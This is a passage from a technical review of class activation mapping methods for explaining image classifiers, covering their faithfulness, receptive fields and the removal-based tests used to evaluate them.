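Cai's argument that averaging helps with noisy gradients does not hold when the head is a single linear layer, because the gradients are then the trained weights. Even if these vary erratically from cell to cell, they are the numbers the network used, so smoothing them describes a different network. The argument is more reasonable for VGG-16, where the gradient depends on which of the head's ReLUs are on.

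Cai's own measurements on VGG-16 give it only weak support:

| Measure | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in confidence, highlighted parts kept (lower is better) | 25.1% | 22.7% |
| Fall in confidence, highlighted parts removed (higher is better) | 35.7% | 38.7% |
| Average brightness of the heatmap | 27.9% | 30.1% |
| Consistency of the heatmap (higher is better) | 90.4 | 89.6 |
| Combined score, ADCC (higher is better) | 78.4 | 78.1 |

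Grad-CAM did better on both removal tests, but its heatmaps were also larger, which improves scores on both. The consistency measure compares an image's heatmaps before and after masking. If noisy gradients were a serious problem for HiResCAM, we would expect its heatmaps to be clearly less consistent than Grad-CAM's, but they were slightly more consistent.

Results from a prostate cancer classifier are similarly mixed. In *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), HiResCAM's heatmaps agreed well with those made by covering patches of the tissue image one at a time. But CAM and Grad-CAM++ did better than HiResCAM on a removal test when larger shares of the image were removed. This may be because a broad heatmap still ranks the less important areas, while a compact one gives little information about them.

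A method can also smooth the gradients without crediting unused cells. SVD-Fusion CAM, by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, arranges the gradients in a matrix $G$ with one row for each cell and one column for each map. Grad-CAM in effect replaces every row with the average row, and so treats each map as equally important in every cell. SVD-Fusion CAM instead finds the spatial pattern that best fits the gradients of all the maps together, and can add further patterns for a closer fit.

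They judge a matrix of weights $W$ by how well it predicts the change in score when the activations change by a small amount $\Delta A$. The error is at most

$$\lVert G - W\rVert_F\,\lVert\Delta A\rVert_F$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the 2×2 example, $G$ has the entries 1, 0, 0 and 0, and Grad-CAM's $W$ has 1/4 four times. The first factor is then $\sqrt{12/16}$, or about 0.87, while for HiResCAM it is 0. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM's bound can never be lower than that of the best single pattern. The two are equal only if a flat pattern happens to be the best.

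The theorem compares only worst cases, so it proves less than the paper's abstract suggests. For a particular change in the activations, Grad-CAM's prediction could still be more accurate. By the same standard, HiResCAM is always at least as good as SVD-Fusion CAM because it keeps all of $G$, so the theorem does not justify discarding any patterns. The justification would have to be noise or better test results.

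But unlike averaging, the method gives no credit to cells that the head doesn't use. Such a cell's row in $G$ is all zeros, so its entry in every pattern the method extracts from $G$ is also zero. In the blind-strip experiment, weights of this kind at the last convolutional layer would give the unused cells no credit, however few patterns the method kept. Noise in the gradients therefore justifies smoothing them, but not spreading credit to cells with no gradient.

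### Which networks are affected

The problem doesn't arise at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet or other network with global average pooling, where Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map. The head of these networks gives a filter's output the same weight at every location, so it can't use the filter in one corner but not in another.

This also limits which networks the blind-strip theorem applies to. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify studying a head with one linear layer by pointing out that such heads have been dominant since ResNet. But ResNet, unlike their network, averages each map before its linear layer. Each weight in a standard ResNet's head therefore covers a whole map, so setting some of the weights to zero can't blind the head to the bottom of the grid.

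The problem affects AlexNet and the VGG family, whose fully connected layers have separate weights for each position. It also affects custom networks that pass their final grid straight to a linear layer, such as the two that Draelos and Carin built. For sensitive uses, they recommend either CAM on a network with global average pooling or HiResCAM on one that ends in a single linear layer. An existing VGG-16 meets neither condition, but HiResCAM is still the safer choice for explaining it, since it at least gives no credit to cells that the head ignores.

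In a ResNet, using one weight per map is safe only at the maps that enter the pooling. If the target layer is earlier, the head includes further convolutions and ReLUs, and the gradient again varies from place to place. People often choose earlier layers to get a finer grid, so the heatmaps that look most precise may also be the ones that a single weight per map distorts most.

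## From the feature-map grid back to the pixels

For a ResNet-50, CAM's credits are exact only for the cells of the 7×7 feature-map grid. Enlarging that grid to 224×224 pixels assumes that each cell describes the pixels beneath it.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the assumption "a huge leap of trust", but says it roughly works because convolutional networks keep information near where it came from. Draelos and Carin also consider enlargement acceptable, because typical networks preserve spatial relationships. How well it works depends on how far the pixels that determine a cell's value can be from the cell's own position.

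### How much of the image a cell depends on

A cell's receptive field is the region of the image whose pixels can affect its value. After one layer of 3×3 filters, the field is 3 pixels wide. A second layer combines neighbouring cells whose fields overlap, which widens the field to 5 pixels, and a third layer widens it to 7. Fields grow faster once the network has shrunk its grid, because neighbouring cells are then further apart in the image. For $L$ layers, where layer $l$ has filters $k_l$ cells wide that move $s_l$ cells at a time, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width as

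$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

A 3×3 convolution, a 2×2 pooling and another 3×3 convolution give 1 + 2 + 1 + 2×2 = 8 pixels. Applied to VGG-16, the formula gives these sizes at the last convolution before each pooling:

| Block | Grid | Square beneath each cell | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224×224 | 1×1 | 5×5 |
| 2 | 112×112 | 2×2 | 14×14 |
| 3 | 56×56 | 4×4 | 40×40 |
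| 4 | 28×28 | 8×8 | 92×92 |
| 5 | 14×14 | 16×16 | 196×196 |

A cell near the middle of the last grid can depend on 77% of the image, but the heatmap assigns that cell's contribution to about 0.5% of it. In ResNet-50's last layer, the receptive fields are wider than the image, so every cell can depend on at least nine-tenths of it.

So a method can attribute the score exactly to the cells and still highlight the wrong pixels. Suppose the horse classifier's watermark is in a corner, and a filter responds to it in a cell 80 pixels away, over the horse's leg. CAM would credit that cell with exactly what it added to the score, and the heatmap would highlight the leg rather than the watermark.

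The heatmap can also be slightly misaligned with the image. In a ResNet with the usual symmetric padding, the receptive fields are centred 0, 32, 64, …, 192 pixels from the top and left edges. Stretching the grid usually puts each value at the centre of its square, at about 16, 48, …, 208 pixels, which shifts the heatmap half a cell down and to the right. VGG-16 avoids this because its 2×2 pooling layers shift the receptive-field centres by the right amount.

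Most pixels in a cell's receptive field have little influence on it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by counting the paths from each pixel to the cell. With three layers of filters 3 cells wide, the seven pixels along a line have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. In two dimensions, the centre pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. They showed that in networks with many layers and random weights, influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field's width grows in proportion to the number itself.

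Applying Luo and colleagues' equal-weights calculation to VGG-16, with pooling treated as averaging, gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 26 pixels. The cell then mostly reflects its own part of the image, but only about 6% of the influence comes from the 16×16 square beneath it. This estimate is rough because training changes the weights, and Luo and colleagues found that the effective field grows during training. It is also an average, so the decisive pixels in a particular photograph could be near the edge of the field.

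### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues proposed Guided Grad-CAM to get finer detail. It multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM heatmap pixel by pixel with a map from guided backpropagation, which passes the gradient back to the image but drops negative signals at every ReLU. The product is a detailed map that is blank wherever the Grad-CAM heatmap is zero.

The detail is misleading, because guided backpropagation barely distinguishes between classes. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, cite a proof that it mainly reconstructs low-level features of the image such as edges, and they say that Guided Grad-CAM has the same problems. Grad-CAM therefore selects a region for the class, and guided backpropagation draws the edges inside it, whether or not the network used them for that class. (Guided Grad-CAM also fails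 a randomisation check.)

The product satisfies neither completeness nor the null-feature property. If a pixel feeds two identical ReLUs below the target layer and the next layer subtracts one output from the other, the pixel can't affect the score. But guided backpropagation can drop the negative path and keep the positive one, so the pixel gets credit if it lies under a bright cell.

### LayerCAM

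A more direct way to get a finer heatmap is to take it from an earlier layer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, designed a method that would work at different layers, mainly so that they could locate objects more accurately. As Eshghi and colleagues describe it, LayerCAM uses the positive gradient at each location instead of one weight for the whole map:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(G^k_{ij})\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

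LayerCAM takes the feature maps and gradients of any layer and produces a heatmap on that layer's grid. It is HiResCAM without the negative gradients. Like HiResCAM, it has the null-feature property for cells, but it isn't complete even when the head is a single linear layer. If one filter's response in a cell adds 4 to the score and another's subtracts 4, LayerCAM credits the cell with 4.

LayerCAM therefore has the same weakness as Grad-CAM++ and would highlight both animals in the earlier cat-and-dog example. At the last layer of a ResNet, it gives the same heatmap as Grad-CAM⁺.

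Using an earlier layer reduces the enlargement problem. In VGG-16's third block, a cell can depend on parts of the image up to 18 pixels outside its square, compared with 90 in the last block. But the gradients at the earlier layer have passed back through more layers and are noisier.

### Combining layers

*Poly-CAM* uses the last layer to decide which regions matter and earlier layers to add detail, without any gradients. It first makes an ordinary heatmap $C_l$ at each of several layers, with map weights found by showing and hiding parts of the image. It then works backward from the last layer, $L$:

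$$P_L = C_L, \qquad P_l = N(C_l)\odot{\uparrow}P_{l+1}$$

The arrow enlarges the coarser map to match the finer one, and $\odot$ multiplies them cell by cell. $N$ divides each value by the average of its block, the group of fine cells under one coarse cell. If a coarse cell is 6 and the four fine cells under it are 6, 2, 0 and 0, dividing by their average gives 3, 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying these by 6 gives 18, 6, 0 and 0, which still average 6.

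Each region therefore keeps roughly the credit it had in the last layer's heatmap, but not exactly, because the enlargement is smooth. If that heatmap was complete, the total stays about the same. However, Poly-CAM divides a cell's credit among the pixels beneath it, so it can't reassign the credit if the cell responded to something further away. The division within a block also depends on an early layer's heatmap, which still uses one weight per feature map.

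In an X-ray of a broken bone, CAM highlighted an area that extended far beyond the fracture, while Poly-CAM highlighted the bone fragment and the irregular edge. This is one selected example, and it shows that Poly-CAM's map agrees with a human's annotations, not that the map is faithful to the network.

Removal tests on 2,000 ImageNet photographs provide better evidence. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, and higher numbers are better. The deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and a fast fall in the network's output is good. "Alone" means the heatmap from that layer, and "combined" means Poly-CAM using that layer and all the later ones in the table.

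| Layer | VGG-16, alone | VGG-16, combined | ResNet-50, alone | ResNet-50, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Second from last | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Fourth from last | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Earliest | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

Combining layers was clearly better than using an early layer alone, but on VGG-16 almost all the gain came from adding a single layer. On ResNet-50, the 14×14 layer alone did as well as all five layers together, so choosing a different target layer would have been enough. In the same tests, LayerCAM with several layers scored 0.44 on VGG-16, compared with 0.40 for Grad-CAM, and both methods scored 0.35 on ResNet-50.

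The combined heatmaps were also fairly stable. On a measure of how much slight random noise in the image can change the heatmap, Poly-CAM scored 0.07 on VGG-16, compared with 0.09 for LayerCAM, 0.06 for Grad-CAM and 0.36 for integrated gradients at the pixels.

### Pruning the network for one image

Khakzar and colleagues go all the way to the pixels, but first remove the parts of the network that matter little for the image in question:

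1. Run the image forward and the class score backward, and give every unit $n_i$ the score $\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial n_i}\,n_i\right|$. A unit here is one cell of one feature map, not a whole map. The score estimates how much the output would change if the unit were zero.
2. Set the units with the lowest scores to zero.
3. Take the gradient of the pruned network's output with respect to the image. The same step at an intermediate layer gives a gradient for each cell.

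This takes only two backward passes. On ResNet-50, removing about half the units did not change the output, and removing about 70% changed it by 15% on average. Removing more than 80% also removed units that contributed a lot.

They argue that the gradient of the pruned network reflects the overall importance of features rather than the effects of tiny changes. This is reasonable, since pruning removes the noise from units that barely affect the output. But the gradient describes a different network from the original, much as CAM did on a rebuilt VGG-16. It also isn't complete, because it gives each pixel a rate of change rather than a contribution.

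Pruning can also break the null-feature property. Suppose a pixel is connected to the score through three units. One adds 2 and the other two subtract 1 each, so the pixel has no net effect. If pruning removes the two units with smaller contributions, the pixel affects the pruned network's output and gets credit. Pixels with no path to the score still get no credit.

Saturation is another risk. A unit with zero gradient scores zero, so the method may remove it even if the output depends on it. Khakzar and colleagues limit the change in output, which should prevent the worst cases, but they set the threshold using an average over 1,000 images, so the change for a single image could be much larger.

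### Choosing the target layer

An earlier target layer gives a finer grid with smaller receptive fields, but leaves more of the network in the head, so the exact results for CAM and HiResCAM no longer hold. If the target is the last convolutional layer in VGG-16's third block, the head gains six convolutional layers and two pooling layers.

The choice of layer also makes it hard to compare methods, since pixel-level methods explain the whole network and CAM methods usually explain only the head. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, therefore ran each method at the image, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer of VGG-11 and ResNet-18. They joined four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. For a class shown in photograph $i$, the localisation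 score is

$$\frac{\text{positive credit inside photograph } i}{\text{positive credit in the whole grid}}$$

Credit spread evenly over the four photographs scores 0.25. With 2,000 attributions per method, every CAM method except LayerCAM had a median score below 0.25 when applied at the image. These methods highlighted edges in all four photographs. Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input also did poorly there, placing positive credit almost as often outside the right photograph as inside.

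At the last layer, however, both did about as well as Grad-CAM. (HiResCAM's formula is gradient times input applied to feature maps.) Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over these pixel-level methods therefore comes largely from its use at the last layer, where the task is easier.

Rao and colleagues extended the comparison to seven networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM performed poorly except near the last layer, while integrated gradients and gradient times input improved steadily with depth. We would expect poor results at early layers from methods that give each map a single weight, because an early filter responds to edges everywhere and one weight can't separate a cat's edges from a dog's. *Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) reports a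 similar decline in localising objects. Even PCS, a method intended for intermediate layers, scored 31% lower at a ResNet's first block than at its last.

These results measure localisation, and all four photographs can influence the class score. If two of them show dogs, a faithful heatmap for one breed may highlight both. A good localisation score can also be misleading. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses special rules to pass credit backward through the network, scored well at every layer with some choices of rule. But Rao and colleagues showed that one of these rules can give high credit to pixels that have no influence on the class score.

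They also ran a rough test of the enlargement assumption. They computed integrated gradients at the pixels, blurred the result, and checked whether it did well on the same images on which Grad-CAM at the last layer did well. The table gives the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores, using the best of six blur widths.

| Network | Integrated gradients | Blurred | Gradient times input | Blurred |
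|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| VGG-19 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

For integrated gradients, the best blur had a standard deviation of about 32 pixels on all four networks, close to the 26 pixels estimated above for a VGG-16 cell. Integrated gradients explains the whole network and needs no enlargement, and on the VGG networks it largely agrees with Grad-CAM about which images are easy or hard. The agreement is much weaker on ResNet-152. The VGG result is encouraging, but it checks location only to within a quarter of the grid.

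Blurring gradient times input barely helped on the ResNets. Rao and colleagues suspect the cause is batch normalisation, which re-centres the values inside the network and so mixes up the signs of contributions. Adding batch normalisation to a VGG-11 removed the benefit of blurring there too.

Blurring integrated gradients preserves the total credit, except for any that spreads past the image border, so they remain nearly complete at the pixels. They lose the null-feature property only near the edges of regions that matter. For a VGG network, blurred integrated gradients seem a better check on a Grad-CAM heatmap than moving Grad-CAM to an earlier layer.

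## Tests that remove or restore parts of the image

Proofs of faithfulness cover only a few kinds of network head, so most papers on CAM methods rely on removal tests. In these tests, researchers delete, keep or restore the pixels that a heatmap highlights and measure how the network's output changes. Eshghi and colleagues list half a dozen such measures in their review and call evaluation in the field fragmented because papers follow different protocols.

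### Deletion and insertion

The two most popular tests, deletion and insertion, come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. The deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the brightest in the heatmap to the faintest.
2. Run the network on the whole image and record its probability for the class.
3. Set the next $N$ pixels in the ranking to a constant value, such as zero, and run the network again.
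4. Repeat step 3 until nothing of the image remains.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve. A small area is good, because it means that the probability fell early.

The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. Here a large area is good. If $I^-_q$ is the image without its top-ranked fraction $q$ of pixels, and $I^+_q$ is the blurred copy with that fraction restored, the two scores are

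$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 P_c(I^-_q)\,dq, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 P_c(I^+_q)\,dq$$

With $n$ equal steps and recorded probabilities $p_0, \dots, p_n$, the area is approximately $\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{p_0}{2} + p_1 + \dots + p_{n-1} + \frac{p_n}{2}\right)$.

Suppose a photograph of a hen has four equal parts: the head, the body, the grass and the sky. One heatmap ranks them in that order, and another swaps the head and the body. The network's probability for "hen" might change as follows.

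| Share of image removed | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Body first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

For the first row, the area is (0.45 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.2625. The heatmaps differ only in the first step, and the one that starts with the part that most affected the network's output scores better on the test.

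A heatmap does well on deletion if its top-ranked pixels are necessary for a high class score, and on insertion if a small number of them are sufficient. In the earlier photograph of two hens, a heatmap that ranks all of one hen before the other could do well on insertion and badly on deletion. Both tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so they can't show whether the credits add up to the class score.

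Petsiuk and colleagues filled in missing pixels differently for the insertion and deletion tests. They used a blurred background for insertion because a classifier may mistake an oval patch of restored image on a plain background for a balloon. Blurring reduces this problem by avoiding sharp edges around the patch, and it also raised every method's insertion score. They didn't use blurring for deletion because a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred patch contained. They describe the aim of the deletion test as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible, which isn't quite the same as removing its evidence.

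On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.123 for deletion and 0.677 for insertion. Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, RISE, did better on both, with 0.108 and 0.727. RISE may have an advantage because it builds its heatmap from much the same kind of measurement as the tests use. It darkens random parts of the image thousands of times and gives each pixel the average class probability when that pixel was visible.

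### Average drop and increase in confidence

Chattopadhay and colleagues tested Grad-CAM++ with two measures that need only one extra run of the network per image. They darken the image by multiplying it by its heatmap. If $y_i$ is the network's probability for the class on image $i$, and $o_i$ is its probability on the darkened version, then for $N$ images

$$\text{Average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,y_i - o_i)}{y_i}, \qquad \text{Increase in confidence} = \frac{100}{N}\,\#\{i : o_i > y_i\}$$

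where $\#$ counts the images that meet the condition. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6 on one image and rises from 0.5 to 0.7 on another, the drops are 25% and 0%. The average drop is 12.5% and the increase in confidence is 50%.

Average drop, which Jung and Oh measured, is the fall in confidence when only the highlighted parts of the image are kept. Cai also reports the reverse measure, average drop in deletion, which removes the highlighted parts by multiplying the image by one minus the heatmap.

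A heatmap scores well on average drop if it keeps enough of the image for the network to recognise the class. Unlike deletion and insertion, average drop depends on the heatmap's values as well as their ranking. Taking the square root of every value would turn 0.25 into 0.5 and leave the ranking unchanged, but would probably lower the average drop because more of the image would remain visible. The measure also counts a fall in confidence from 2% to 1% the same as a fall from 100% to 50%.

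Increase in confidence does not measure the size of each rise. It also detects little when the network is already almost certain of its answer, because confidence can barely rise further.

### A heatmap that highlights everything

The easiest way to get a low average drop is to keep the whole image. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) exploited this with Fake-CAM, the absurd method mentioned earlier, in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*. Its heatmap is 1 everywhere except in the top left pixel, where it is 0, regardless of the image, class or network. They compared Fake-CAM with real methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the VGG-16 results, with areas as percentages.

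| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Increase in confidence (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 |

Fake-CAM had by far the lowest average drop on all six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested. In their results, Score-CAM had a higher increase in confidence than Fake-CAM on ResNet-101 (47.9% against 44.0%) and ResNeXt-101 (47.7% against 42.4%), although they say Fake-CAM had the highest on all six.

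Fake-CAM's increase in confidence is close to what we would expect by chance. Darkening one corner pixel changes the probability very slightly, raising it in a little under half of the images. A score of 45% can therefore come from a heatmap that barely changes the image.

Fake-CAM scored poorly on the deletion test with VGG-16, but much better than Grad-CAM on the insertion test. Nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels share the highest score, so the order in which they are inserted depends on how the software breaks ties. An order unrelated to the network therefore did better than Grad-CAM at finding pixels that were enough for recognition.

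That result may depend heavily on the set-up. Petsiuk and colleagues got an insertion score of 0.615 for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, about three times the 0.196 that Poppi and colleagues got. Their deletion scores were almost the same, at 0.109 and 0.111 respectively, so the most likely cause is a difference in the insertion test's starting image. Scores from different papers are comparable only if such details match.

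### ADCC

Poppi and colleagues' solution, ADCC, combines average drop with two other measures, coherence and complexity. Let $H(x)$ be the heatmap for image $x$, with values from 0 to 1.

- Coherence is the correlation between the original heatmap and the heatmap that the same method produces for the darkened image, $x \odot H(x)$. They rescale the correlation from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1.
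- Complexity is the heatmap's total brightness, as a share of the maximum possible.

ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three, with complexity and average drop reversed so that higher is better:

$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherence}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{Average drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

For Score-CAM on VGG-16, coherence was 93.8%, complexity 20.3% and average drop 26.1%, which gives an ADCC of 81.7%. Grad-CAM++ scored 75.7% and Grad-CAM 53.5%. Fake-CAM had perfect coherence and almost no average drop, but its complexity was 100%, so the 1 − complexity term in ADCC was close to zero. A harmonic mean is close to zero if any of its terms is, so Fake-CAM's ADCC was 0.01%.

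ADCC penalises a heatmap that covers the whole image, but other uninformative heatmaps could still score well. For example, a heatmap with a bright spot at the centre of every image contains no information about the network, but its coherence is perfect because it never changes. If its complexity were 30% and its average drop were 35%, its ADCC would be 75.6%, practically the same as Grad-CAM++'s score on VGG-16. An average drop of 35% seems possible because ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the centre.

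The complexity penalty also favours small heatmaps, even when a large one would be more faithful. A network that recognises a forest from its texture, for example, may use the whole photograph. The penalty can outweigh large differences in average drop, too. On ResNeXt-50, the average drop was 28.1% for Grad-CAM and 7.2% for Score-CAM, yet Grad-CAM had a slightly higher ADCC (76.1% against 75.4%) because its heatmaps were smaller.

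Cai acknowledges that Fake-CAM scores well on several of these measures and calls for better ones. Cai still uses increase in confidence as one of three main measures for ShapleyCAM, along with ADCC and average drop in deletion.

### Lost evidence or a damaged image?

All of these tests run the network on images unlike any in its training data. This creates the problem Sundararajan and colleagues described, in which the probability may fall because the image is damaged rather than because evidence was removed.

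In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% on intact photographs to 0.5% on the damaged ones. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognise the class, but the original network couldn't use it.

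This is an extreme case, since few heatmaps highlight 90% of an image, and it doesn't prove that removing a small region has the same effect. But the deletion curve continues until the image is blank, so every deletion score includes some steps with this much of the image removed.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the network so that damaged images are no longer unfamiliar. They call it ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

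1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks at each level.
5. Compare the accuracies with those for pixels removed at random. A good method should make accuracy fall further.

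They applied this to 18 variants of pixel-level methods on three datasets. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random removal, and often did worse. These three methods also did no better than a simple edge detector that uses nothing from the network. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of the image, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did far better than random removal.

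Two later studies used ROAR to test Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Hooker and colleagues hadn't tested any CAM method. Khakzar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and their own pruned gradients clearly beat the other methods. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM was again among the best. With integrated gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

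Part of Grad-CAM's success may come from its smooth heatmaps. The 2021 study's own method, InputIBA, did slightly worse than Grad-CAM at first and about equally well after the researchers smoothed its heatmaps. A newly trained network can often infer a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing region. ROAR therefore favours methods that mark pixels in contiguous regions, as CAM methods always do.

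### A retrained network is a different network

ROAR measures the accuracy of newly trained networks, not the one that produced the heatmaps. If faithful heatmaps of the horse classifier highlight the watermark, ROAR removes the watermark from all the training images, and the new network learns to recognise horses by their shape. Its accuracy barely falls, so ROAR gives the faithful heatmaps a poor score.

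Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant information can hide a feature's importance in this way. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If it doesn't fall, either those pixels were unimportant or the image contained the same information elsewhere. They recommend removing pixels at several levels, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. That wouldn't help with the horses, because their shape is a different clue rather than another copy of the watermark.

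Their demonstration on artificial data has the same problem. They generated examples with 16 features as

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The class depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only four features carry information about the class, because the vector $a$ is zero for the other 12. All 16 features share the noise $\eta$, in amounts given by $d$, and $\epsilon$ is further noise. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the 12 uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a bad ranking.

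But the original model did use the uninformative features. If the further noise is independent for each feature, the fitted weights are proportional to

$$a - \frac{a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2 + 0.01}\,d$$

which is generally nonzero even where $a$ is zero. The model uses the 12 features to cancel the shared noise in the other four, so its predictions really do depend on them. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. Retraining therefore reveals which features carry information about the class, whereas a faithful attribution should show which features the original model used.

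ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 damaged versions of their datasets, including some in which they kept the highlighted pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each.

### A mask's shape can reveal the class

Retraining creates another problem, analysed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022). Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap highlights the object, and the test replaces the object with grey. The retrained network can learn to answer from the position of the grey patch. Its accuracy stays high, so the heatmap wrongly appears to have missed the object under ROAR.

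They express this using mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the filled image, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask's shape. The third term offsets the second if the mask is hard to recover from the filled image. But if every missing pixel has the same obvious colour, the network can recover the mask exactly, so the third term is zero.

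Rong and colleagues tested how much information about the class a mask contains by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without pixel values. With the most informative masks, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. The class information in masks may partly explain why several methods did worse than random in ROAR, since a random mask contains none.

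### Filling that is harder to detect

Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to spot the averages. When a small network was trained to find the filled pixels, these were much harder to identify than pixels filled with a constant colour.

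They compared ROAD with the older approach using eight variants of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation on CIFAR-10. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two tests put the methods in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Tests compared | Constant colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked pixels first and lowest-ranked first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
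| Highest-ranked pixels first and lowest-ranked first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest-ranked first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest-ranked first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a constant colour, which method did best depended on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. One variant of integrated gradients was the best of four in one order and the worst in the other, but with the new filling it was the best in both.

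Because the correlations in the last two rows are high, Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. This reduced the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. ROAD also tests the original network, so the most serious objection to ROAR does not apply to it.

Agreement between tests doesn't prove that either is right, and high agreement with retraining is weaker evidence if retraining measures the wrong thing. Rong and colleagues note that some disagreement may be desirable, since one method may be better at finding important pixels and another at finding unimportant ones.

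It's also uncertain how well the filling works for CAM heatmaps, which Rong and colleagues didn't test. Their method relies on each missing pixel resembling its neighbours. Removing pixels according to a CAM heatmap takes out whole regions, and averaging across a large hole produces a smooth smear. A network could probably still recognise the smear's outline, and the images would still be unlike its training data.

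### The fill affects which method wins

No simple fill appears to solve the problem. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried constant colours, random noise, local averages and several other fills. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the fill that someone could choose a fill to favour a particular method.

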